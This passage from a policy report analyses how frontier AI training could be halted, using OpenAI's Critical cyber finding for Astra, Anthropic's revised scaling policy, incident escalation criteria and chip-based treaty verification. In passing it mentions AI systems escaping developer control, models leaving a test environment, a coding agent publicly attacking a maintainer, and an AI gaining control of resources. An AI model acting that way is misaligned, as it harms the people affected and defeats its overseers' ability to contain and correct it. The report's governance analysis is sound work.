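The conclusions of 7 August and 1 September concern the same fact but use different standards of proof. On 7 August, the evidence was preliminary evaluations from the previous few days and expert opinion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says only that Astra performed too well to "rule out" the Critical level, which requires only that the possibility remain open. To say that Astra met the level, OpenAI needed evidence that it had the capability.

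OpenAI spent the 25 days in between collecting that evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

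"Cannot rule out" means that the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above some small number, while "meets" means that it is above some large one. OpenAI gave no figure for either. OpenAI's August wording resembles the IAEA's "not able to verify", because both put the burden on showing that the danger is absent.

A standard like this is quick, but it becomes easier to meet as models improve, whether or not they are dangerous. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but warned that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. If companies become unable to rule out a capability in any new model, a halt triggered whenever a company "cannot rule out" that capability would soon be permanent. Better tests would make it easier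 to rule capabilities out, and the rule would give developers a reason to build them.

OpenAI was most cautious when it was least sure whether Astra had reached the Critical level. It restarted the large training run, with stricter controls already in place, four days before it declared that Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes the declaration as the first for any model. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to customers with restrictions on its most advanced hacking abilities.

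On a favourable reading of this sequence, the low standard in August gave OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards, and the company had dealt with the danger by the time it was established. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI declared the threshold crossed only once doing so had no downside for the company. The dates fit both accounts, and outsiders have no independent record of the deliberations that would show which is right.

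It is also unclear whether OpenAI fully followed its own policy. It continued smaller-scale work on Astra while improving its controls. If the duty to halt begins when a model may be Critical, that looks like a partial breach. If the duty begins only with a firm determination, OpenAI never had to halt, because by 1 September it considered its safeguards sufficient. The Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards on models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" the Critical level, but ties the halt to reaching that level. In 2025, OpenAI had also expected to update the policy before any model reached it. On 18 August, OpenAI was still rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

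Only OpenAI had the authority to answer such questions, as it was both the source party and the deciding body. It wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results, chose how much to pause and decided when it had done enough. Outside testers could advise it, and OpenAI said in August that it would involve government agencies and safety organisations, but none of them could make the decision.

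The company still accepted burdens it could have avoided. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for the new monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. It also describes a much smaller halt trigger inside the company. When monitors raise their most serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The standard of proof for pausing can be very low because a mistaken pause stops only one piece of work for a short time.

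### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

OpenAI's pauses applied only to OpenAI. Anthropic had by then dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, published in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this as a general commitment.

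Anthropic said that the risk to the world depends on all developers. If one stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic considered this likely enough to prepare for, but did not claim that it had already happened.

Under the policy, Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

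This leaves out the situation in which a restraint would probably matter most, when several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. The policy does not then require Anthropic to wait, even if tests show beyond doubt that its model has crossed a threshold. The requirement to stop no longer depends only on Anthropic's own model. Anthropic also has to establish facts about its competitors that it may be unable to observe.

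OpenAI's policy has a narrower exception of the same kind. If another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it publicly says it is doing so, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remains more protective than the other company.

Critics can fairly say that a promise to stop is worth little if a developer drops it because of competition, but Anthropic's reasoning is still a good argument for a field-wide halt. Anthropic itself asks for what this report calls an outside deciding body when it writes that third parties should ideally govern all frontier developers and decide whether their arguments for safety are adequate.

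Later versions kept the basic change. Version 3.1, of April 2026, explicitly left Anthropic free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has the appendix on commitments related to competitors. In October the company said it would publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

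On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for AI research. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no particular safety or security risk had prompted the six-week training delay, so it was not a response to a crossed threshold. This was a voluntary, unconditional pause by one company, which can end it when it likes. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

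## Where the emergency model fits AI and where it fails

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to pause in 2026, and neither decision bound anyone else. An international body could instead decide for every frontier developer, much as the WHO's Director-General declares an emergency. The case for this model rests on three premises:

1. AI could do harm that is very fast or impossible to repair, so the deciding body must be able to act before the harm occurs.
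2. A dangerous capability can appear without anyone breaking a rule, so the body must be able to act without a culprit.
3. No developer wants to stop alone, so the decision must bind all of them at once.

If all three are true, a hazard declaration suits AI better than a violation finding does. The Ebola declaration of May 2026 shows that it is possible to act early without blaming anyone. But a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) does not legally require anyone to stop what they are doing. To halt AI training, a declaration would need the binding force of a Security Council decision such as Resolution 1540, or of a treaty whose parties accept in advance a duty to halt.

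### A test for AI emergencies

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, made the fullest attempt so far to build an emergency test for AI. They wanted to know when an AI incident calls for an international response and not just a national one. They studied emergency and risk systems in other fields, including the IHR, nuclear accident reporting and aviation safety, and chose eight criteria from 27 candidates. An assessor works through them roughly in this order:

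1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the incident within the agreed scope? Some governments would leave out military uses, for example.
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a pattern of related incidents?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is the harm on a five-level scale?
6. Could it spread across borders?
7. Is any of the harm irreversible, with effects in other countries?
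8. Was it a near miss that reveals a risk other developers or countries share?

The assessor then escalates the incident to trigger international mobilisation, sends other governments an alert, or takes no action.

The conditions for immediate escalation are modeled on the four diseases that states must always report under the IHR. They include expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and an AI system's escape from its developer's control. Nobody has to show that harm has occurred. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that in these cases the time to intervene is short and no single party can see the whole path from the event to the harm.

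Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because an assessor can rarely establish it early on, and because the IHR apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. They then tried the criteria on ten incidents.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, including minors, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
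| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-written news | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network of websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, an agent platform, in under three minutes | Alert |
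| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot that may have involved AI | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The exercise shows that an assessor can reach a definite answer from public information, but not that the answer is right. Ten incidents are a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might classify some of them differently. The ricin case is the most debatable. They discarded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, although they praise the IHR for not requiring a confirmed cause before a state reports an outbreak. A body modelled on the WHO would probably have asked India for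 more information before discarding the case.

At least three of the five escalated cases (the images, the ChatGPT users and the influence campaigns) built up from many small events. A disease outbreak also consists of many infections, but they share one pathogen and usually have a traceable beginning.

### What existing rules would miss

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and found four blind spots.

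Some rules require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer can see that someone has stolen its model but is unlikely to learn what the thief later does with it.

Both laws also assess incidents one at a time, so a large number of small harms may never trigger a report. European financial regulation addresses this problem for banks. If a bank has several minor computer failures with the same apparent cause within six months, and together they meet the criteria for a major incident, the bank must treat them as one.

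Other thresholds are legal phrases that nobody can test quickly. Under the AI Act, one kind of serious incident is an infringement of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", and lawyers could argue for months over whether one had occurred.

The emergency model still misses ongoing harms that had no starting event, such as the distress among ChatGPT users. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring a normal level for each kind of harm and escalating when the level jumps or stays above normal. That would require agreed categories of harm and continuous monitoring by the developers, and neither exists yet.

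Their criteria also have a gap as a basis for a halt, because they require an incident. The Hugging Face break-in, three months after the paper appeared, would probably have met the condition on escape from a developer's control. OpenAI's announcement in September that Astra had reached the Critical level probably would not have met any of the criteria, because the evidence came from tests and expert trials. An agreement that sets a capability threshold would need to add test results to the list of immediate conditions.

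Waiting for an incident could also be too slow. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread through shared infrastructure almost instantly, so defenders had no time to detect it first, and it did over $10 billion of damage. A decision that took two days, as the WHO's did on Ebola, would have come too late.

### From escalation to a halt

Gomez and colleagues supply much of X in the hazard template, but they leave Y, the response, to each government.

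*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. The trigger that Gomez and colleagues propose is one answer, but people could still dispute what counts as an escape. For example, OpenAI's models left their test environment in July, but OpenAI could presumably have switched them off at any time.

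*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding international rules on AI may be possible only after a crisis, and that governments should prepare the necessary powers and treaties beforehand. Each country would pass emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies quickly and impose "temporary operational restrictions", subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. National AI safety institutes would act as the technical authorities. Governments would also draft treaties in advance, as they did with the 2016 amendment on refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. That draft was ready years before enough countries agreed to adopt it.

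Even with an automatic trigger, a body must still establish that the condition has been met. National powers would bind only the developers within each country's reach, so the United States could stop OpenAI while DeepSeek kept operating.

China's national emergency response plan, issued in February 2025, also lists AI risks alongside such dangers as epidemics and cyberattacks. That April, Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. The Chinese government therefore accepts that AI can cause an emergency, which may make a shared definition of one easier to negotiate. But Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. They also think the United States sees no reason to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. They wrote in March, before the two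 governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but nothing either has announced since would give an international body access to a model.

### Four things that outbreaks have in common

The WHO's system also depends on four features of outbreaks that its rules largely take for granted:

- The hazard comes from outside the parties.
- The affected state wants help.
- The measures fall mainly on others.
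- The event ends.

AI lacks all four to some extent. A mismatch is one of degree if the parties could repair it by redrafting the declaration, for instance with a wider definition or more generous terms. It is one of kind if repairing it requires something a hazard declaration cannot provide, such as a power to deal with a party that refuses to comply.

### A hazard that somebody built

It seems odd to treat a hazard created by an AI model like a natural disaster. No government wants an Ebola outbreak, but a frontier developer chooses to train its model, spends a lot of money on it and hopes to profit from the capabilities that might lead to a declaration. A critic might say that a no-fault procedure lets the developer off too lightly.

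But the IHR already cover hazards that people create, such as a virus that escapes from a laboratory. Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI, since states build reactors on purpose and benefit from them. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states adopted a convention that requires them to notify the IAEA of any nuclear accident whose radioactive effects could cross a border. The duty depends on where the radiation may go, and nobody has to establish fault first. A no-fault declaration also doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits or penalties afterwards.

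Even if an emergency declaration assigns no legal blame, the press may still blame someone. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from COVID-19 that a crisis is least likely to produce lasting international rules when its origin is disputed, when experts have become politicised, or when people can blame particular actors instead of recognising a shared weakness. There are so few frontier developers that everyone would know whose model had prompted the declaration. Governments might then spend the first weeks arguing about OpenAI or DeepSeek, as they argued about Wuhan.

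Dangerous AI capabilities also have legitimate uses. Software companies can use a model that finds unknown flaws to fix their own products, so some people would oppose a halt even if they accepted every fact about the danger. The deciding body can count the lost benefits as part of C, the harm done by a needless halt, and raise the threshold for declaring a hazard. Declarations are therefore harder to justify for AI than for Ebola, but the difference is one of degree.

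### Whether the source party would welcome it

The Congo and Uganda agreed to the declaration of May 2026. A government with an outbreak can expect money, laboratory support and any available vaccines, but it may also fear border closures.

In an outbreak, the country where the hazard begins usually suffers first and most. With AI, the developer might be in the United States while an AI-enabled attack hits hospitals in Kenya or Brazil. Climate change divides countries in a similar way. Pacific island states emit very little but face rising seas, and they have long wanted the world to recognise climate change as a health emergency. PINA's *WHO Regional Director Dr Piukala backs calls to declare climate crisis* (2026) reports that the WHO's director for the Western Pacific supports this. Other countries would bear most of the cost of cutting emissions.

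So an AI developer has little use for the kind of help the WHO arranges. But a field-wide halt would restrain its rivals, which it cannot do alone. The laboratory employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were asking for roughly this kind of help.

If the most advanced model triggers the halt, its developer's rivals have to stop while they are behind, which would make them suspicious. Their governments could reasonably ask whether the leader had encouraged the declaration to protect its position. The agreement could reduce this suspicion by letting the others train up to a fixed level below the threshold during the halt. Whether a developer would disclose a dangerous result is a separate problem, but its attitude to the halt depends largely on the terms, so this mismatch with the emergency model is also a matter of degree.

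### Who has to bear the cost

Even for disease, it is only partly true that emergency measures fall mainly on others. In May 2026 the WHO asked far more of the Congo and Uganda than of anyone else. But governments elsewhere could easily protect themselves by turning travellers away, which put the burden on other people.

As a result, governments tend to do more than the WHO recommends, as many did during the West African Ebola epidemic. States considered this tendency when they wrote the IHR. As Gomez and colleagues point out, one stated purpose of the rules is to avoid "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade".

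With a halt to AI training, developers are tempted to do too little. Suppose halting costs each of five developers 10. Each developer's halt reduces the expected losses from an AI disaster by 20, a benefit the five share equally.

| | Cost to each developer | Benefit to each developer | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer halts alone | 10 | 4 | −6 for that developer |
| All five halt | 10 | 20 | +10 |

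All five developers are better off if everyone stops. But whatever the others do, each gains by carrying on, because it would lose 10 by halting and get back only 4. The numbers are invented, and a developer might care about more than its own losses. But the pattern will hold whenever a developer bears the full loss from stopping and receives only a share of the safety.

The WHO's declaration works mainly by informing governments that already have reasons to protect themselves. In this example, every developer could believe the declaration and still keep training. Only a binding duty, with some consequence for breaking it, would change their incentives.

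The response to the pandemic in 2020 is a good counterexample. Many governments closed their own schools and businesses at enormous cost, although nobody could order them to. But by then the virus was spreading among their own citizens. A government might halt AI training on its territory for the same reason after a visible disaster, whereas a hazard declaration is supposed to work before one. Having fewer parties would also make a halt easier to secure. If only two shared the benefit, each would recover 10 from its own halt and break even, which is one reason a bargain between Washington and Beijing looks more practical than a global one.

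Even with only two parties, each would want to know what happens if the other cheats. A hazard declaration cannot settle that, because it is not about anyone's conduct. The mismatch over costs is therefore a difference in kind, not degree.

### A hazard that does not end

Epidemiologists can tell when an outbreak is shrinking by estimating how many people each patient infects. If that number stays below one, the outbreak dies out and the WHO can end the emergency.

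AI capabilities do not fade in this way. A trained model is a set of files that its developer can store or copy indefinitely. If someone publishes or steals the weights, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Even deleting the only copy would not restore the earlier situation, because the developer would still know how to train another model and its rivals would know that the capability is achievable. As methods improve, achieving it would also take less computing power. If X is "a model with this capability exists", X may stay true permanently.

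Climate campaigners have already tested whether the WHO's rules can cover a standing hazard that people made. On 17 May 2026, the day Tedros declared the Ebola emergency, the Pan-European Commission on Climate and Health asked the WHO to declare climate change a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as well. The WHO's regional director for Europe had convened the commission, an independent advisory body chaired by former Icelandic prime minister Katrín Jakobsdóttir. According to its *Call to Action*, the commission heard from 47 political leaders, scientists, practitioners and others over almost a year.

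Harmer and colleagues had already argued that the WHO should treat climate change like a global threat from a specific disease. A report publicised by the UK Health Alliance on Climate Change (2022) had also called the WHO's definition of a PHEIC too narrow and urged the WHO to revise it.

Climate change is hard to fit under the IHR because of the word "event", not because humans cause it. ORF Middle East, a research institute, explains that an event generally means an outbreak of disease or an occurrence that could cause one, so most people see climate change as a risk factor for emergencies rather than an emergency in itself.

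According to WHO's *Climate change is a health crisis* (2026), the commission accepts that the IHR were designed for "time-bound epidemic events" and regards that as the problem. It argues that the lack of a formal emergency has allowed governments to treat climate change as a chronic background condition. Robb Butler, WHO Europe's special representative for climate and health, agrees that climate change does not fit the rules, and describes the commission as "looking for an alarm bell to press" in WHO's *Here we have a catastrophic event* (2026).

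The interview with Butler also overstates what a declaration can do by presenting it as a source of binding obligations for states. A climate PHEIC would alert governments to a problem they have heard about for decades, but it could not make any of them burn less coal. In early June the WHO was still discussing the request, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Should climate change be declared a global health emergency?* (2026).

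One way around the difficulty would be to declare an emergency over particular episodes, such as heatwaves, which have a beginning and an end. LSHTM's *What leaders must do to tackle the climate and health crisis* (2026) cites researchers' estimates that heat killed about 24,000 people in 854 European cities in the summer of 2025, and that almost 70% of those deaths were attributable to climate change. But measures against a heatwave protect people from the heat without reducing emissions, just as shutting down one rogue AI agent would leave the model it runs on intact.

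The declaration could also be renewed repeatedly, as in the eleven-year polio emergency. But companies and governments might accept one three-month halt and not forty in a row, and by the end few people would still take the declaration as a warning.

AI fits the idea of an event better than climate change does, because a system crosses a capability threshold on a particular date, and an agreement could treat the first crossing as the event. The idea is harder to apply afterward, when the capability remains and more developers have it.

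The parties could define X more narrowly, as a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. OpenAI effectively took this view when it released Astra two days after declaring it Critical. As long as the developer controls the model, it can end that hazard by adding safeguards, although the parties would have to agree on what counts as adequate. The narrower definition doesn't help once the weights have been stolen or published. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may also fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. A halt to training would then leave the existing danger in place, but it could still keep a worse one from appearing while others strengthened their defences, which may be reason enough to order it.

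Governments usually manage lasting hazards through permanent rules that don't depend on an emergency continuing. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but it still inspects the two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, that keep the virus. Under the EU's Seveso III directive, the operator of a chemical site that holds more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance has safety duties, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Regulators require banks to hold more capital if their failure could cause other banks to fail.

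AI could have a similar arrangement, in which a declaration stops training when a capability first appears and anyone who holds such a model afterwards has permanent duties. The persistence of capabilities, like the problem of cost, is therefore a fundamental mismatch between AI and the emergency model. Better drafting can account for a hazard that somebody built and a source party that needs persuading, but it cannot make a rival stop against its own interest or keep a dangerous model secure for decades. Both of those require duties that a party can be found to have broken.

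## Where the non-compliance model fits AI and where it fails

Unlike a hazard declaration, a violation finding names the party that has to change its behaviour and gives other governments grounds to penalise that party if it refuses.

In some ways the non-compliance model suits AI better than it would suit disease. Nobody chooses to start an Ebola outbreak, but every frontier model has a developer that decided to train it and that operates under some government's laws. The parties can also write the duties before anyone knows who will break them, so a government later accused of a violation cannot easily claim that its rivals wrote the rule to target it. Finding a violation also identifies who to sanction, which declaring a hazard does not.

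The idea goes back at least to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which suggested an organisation, partly comparable to the IAEA, that would set safety standards and might check whether governments follow them. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult".

The IAEA monitors material that inspectors can weigh, and so far it has found only fairly weak states in non-compliance. Frontier AI comes from private companies. Most of them operate in the world's two most powerful countries, and several are at about the same stage.

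### Duties of conduct and duties of result

A party can only violate a duty that already binds it. A developer may learn only after training that its model has crossed a capability threshold. In that case, the developer has broken no rule unless the agreement prohibited crossing that threshold.

Drafters could write a rule such as "No party shall create a model that can do X." This is a duty of result, which a party breaches if the outcome occurs, however careful it was. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before its developer trains it. A careful developer could therefore break the rule by accident, and a reckless one could comply by luck. Few governments would accept sanctions on those terms.

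A duty of conduct requires a party to do specific things or refrain from them. An AI agreement could include at least four.

| Duty | Example of a breach | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A developer trains past an agreed checkpoint without evaluating the model | Dated evaluation records |
| Notify | It starts a large training run without declaring it | Declarations, compared with chip use |
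| Secure | It stores model weights below the agreed security standard | Access logs and trial break-ins |
| Stop | It keeps training after the duty to halt has begun | Chip logs and power use |

Inspectors don't have to settle what a model can do before finding that its developer broke one of these duties. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on such duties. Before any training run above 10²² operations, a government must report the code, the data and the expected amount of compute. It must also report and halt any run it discovers above the limits.

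The draft also removes the need to prove intent, because unauthorised development beyond the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This resembles the nuclear rule on diversion "for purposes unknown".

A developer can fully meet its conduct duties of testing, notification and security and still produce a dangerous model. Only the duty to stop deals with that, and something has to trigger it. A compute limit does so automatically, but a capability threshold requires someone to decide that a model has crossed it, and that decision is a hazard declaration.

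### Counting chips instead of capability

Unlike the weight of plutonium, which is the same on any accurate scale, an AI model's measured capability depends on the tasks used to test it. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are roughly as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to use a computer by sight. It estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Two governments could therefore test the same model competently and reach very different conclusions.

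Chips are easier to count. Under the draft treaty, each government would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, listing its location and the type and number of chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Governments would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would stay in the register until someone certified its destruction. This is close to how the IAEA accounts for nuclear material.

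The figure of 16 is based on how long that many H100s would take to reach the compute limits. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. Inspectors can therefore leave alone owners with only a few chips.

Inspectors have less room for error when a country has a large stock of chips. Suppose it has a million H100s and inspectors account for 99% of them. The missing 10,000 could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours at full speed, or in about three days at a more realistic 40%. The large plutonium plant has the same problem, since a 1% measurement error there amounts to ten significant quantities.

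Even a perfect count of compute would be an imperfect measure of capability, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, sometimes suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or around two years of ordinary progress.

Models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer. For this reason, Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, calls training compute a "warning indicator, not capability itself". Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think governments can probably see each other's AI projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change.

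An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, rejects the whole approach. It says that treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over the inputs to it. But those inputs include compute and chip factories, which inspectors can count, so the objection is stronger against a limit on capability than against a limit on chips.

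Chips that could be used to break the rules also do legitimate work. Daley notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Similarly, a computing cluster may serve customers, scientists and the armed forces. Inspectors trying to find out what a cluster has been used for may need to see things that its owner has good reasons to hide.

### The developers close behind

A finding against one developer leaves the others free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that stopping the leading developer would delay a dangerous capability by months, and the company that then reached it might have broken no rule.

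This objection is much weaker under a standing limit. If the agreement already forbids everyone to train above 10²⁴ operations, rivals cannot lawfully catch up with the violator, so the finding only has to deal with the violator. The objection matters most when the agreement consists of duties to test, notify and secure, because a developer that fulfils them can continue development.

A violation found late may also be impossible to reverse. Unlike diverted plutonium, which a state can return to safeguards, a model that others have copied cannot be taken back. Daley says that detecting a forbidden run only at that stage "provides information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training and a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity.

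### How a state answers for a company

The IAEA's agreements bind states, and an AI treaty would too, although companies do most of the training. Under the general law of state responsibility, a government is responsible for a company's conduct only if it directs, controls or adopts that conduct. The treaty therefore has to give each government its own duty to restrain companies. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party agrees not to exceed the training limits and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so.

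Responsibility would then work in steps:

1. The treaty obliges the state to keep its companies within the limits.
2. The state passes a law that forbids companies to exceed them and sets penalties.
3. A national agency enforces the law, and international inspectors check its work.
4. If a company exceeds the limits, the state must stop it. A state that fails to do so is itself in violation.

Congress has written treaty obligations into American law before. It passed a law in 1998 to bind American companies to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

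The non-compliance model is harder to apply when a company cheats in secret even though its government has done everything reasonable to prevent it. The state is then in violation if it owes a duty of result, but not if it owes only a duty of conduct. The draft treaty can be read either way, since "not permit" suggests a duty of conduct, but another article says that each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence, which suggests a duty of result. A duty of conduct is more lenient and would tempt governments to supervise their companies badly, while a duty of result would put a government at legal risk for something it didn't know about.

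Nuclear safeguards tend to hold a state responsible for failing to report nuclear activity, even if its government did not know about it. South Korea's government said in 2004 that it had not known about its scientists' enrichment experiments, but the state was still responsible for the failure to report them. The IAEA's Board then took South Korea's cooperation into account when it decided not to find non-compliance. An AI agreement could likewise hold the state responsible for correcting a breach, but reserve sanctions for a government that knew about it or refused to act.

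Companies can also divide their work between countries. Scher and colleagues consider a firm in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They would make each state responsible for the part of any banned research done on its territory.

Governments would still depend on companies for much of what they know. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. A government would also have to catch violations by its own developers and answer for them, yet it may want those developers to win.

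### When the accused has a veto

None of the six states that the IAEA's Board has found in non-compliance is a permanent member of the Security Council. The NPT requires comprehensive safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises are also the Council's five permanent members. The IAEA's history therefore offers little evidence about what happens when inspectors accuse a great power. With AI, such accusations would be the usual case, because the United States and China host most of the leading developers.

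ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* explains that binding action by the Council needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or other enforcement measures. The United States could therefore lawfully veto sanctions against itself over an American developer's conduct.

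A state without a veto may still avoid Security Council action if a permanent member protects it. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called Iran's referral "an exercise in futility" because he expected Russia and China to protect Iran. Goldschmidt's proposal that the Council approve consequences in advance would not solve this problem for AI, since the permanent members would have to vote for measures aimed at themselves.

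Scher and colleagues bypass the Security Council but run into the same difficulty. Their Executive Council begins with the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself, or even an inspection of a suspicious site on its territory. To compensate, each would gather its own intelligence. A party with "credible evidence" of forbidden development could then take protective action, which would normally start with sanctions but could go as far as sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware.

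In practice, this lets the rival decide whether a violation has occurred, under a vague standard of proof. Arms control has worked this way before, with mixed results. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. The accusation led to the end of the treaty without restoring compliance. Many agreements lack even a formal process for such accusations. According to Uppsala University (2026), nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all.

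The draft treaty makes better use of the veto in one provision, which requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve in writing any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. If they disagree, the run doesn't start, so the veto restrains both sides, whereas in a dispute over a violation it prevents a finding and protects the accused. Either government could abuse this power to hold back the other's industry, though it would risk the same treatment in return.

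### What a fifteen-month delay would cost

The Board took 15 months to send its second finding on Iran to the Security Council. A simple formula shows how far AI might advance during a similar delay:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

METR's original chart showed that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, task length would grow about 13-fold in fifteen months (3.75 doublings). A developer whose model could do a day's work when the body found a violation might have one that could do 13 days' work by the time of the referral.

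In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) gives a slightly faster rate from METR's November update, citing the news site The Information. The slowest rate in the table is only an illustration.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 15 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 4.2 | 18 times |
| 4 months | 3.75 | 13 times |
| 8 months | 1.9 | Nearly 4 times |

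Recent models come closest to the first row. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-5, released in August 2025, could finish tasks that take people three hours. Faisal puts the figure for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, task length grew about 13-fold in 13 months, doubling about every three and a half months. All of that growth fell within the Board's delay. The close match with the first row is partly luck, because METR changed its tasks in between.

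The measurements become less reliable as the tasks get longer. Before the November update, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. In January, only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more (METR 2026). Lee points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

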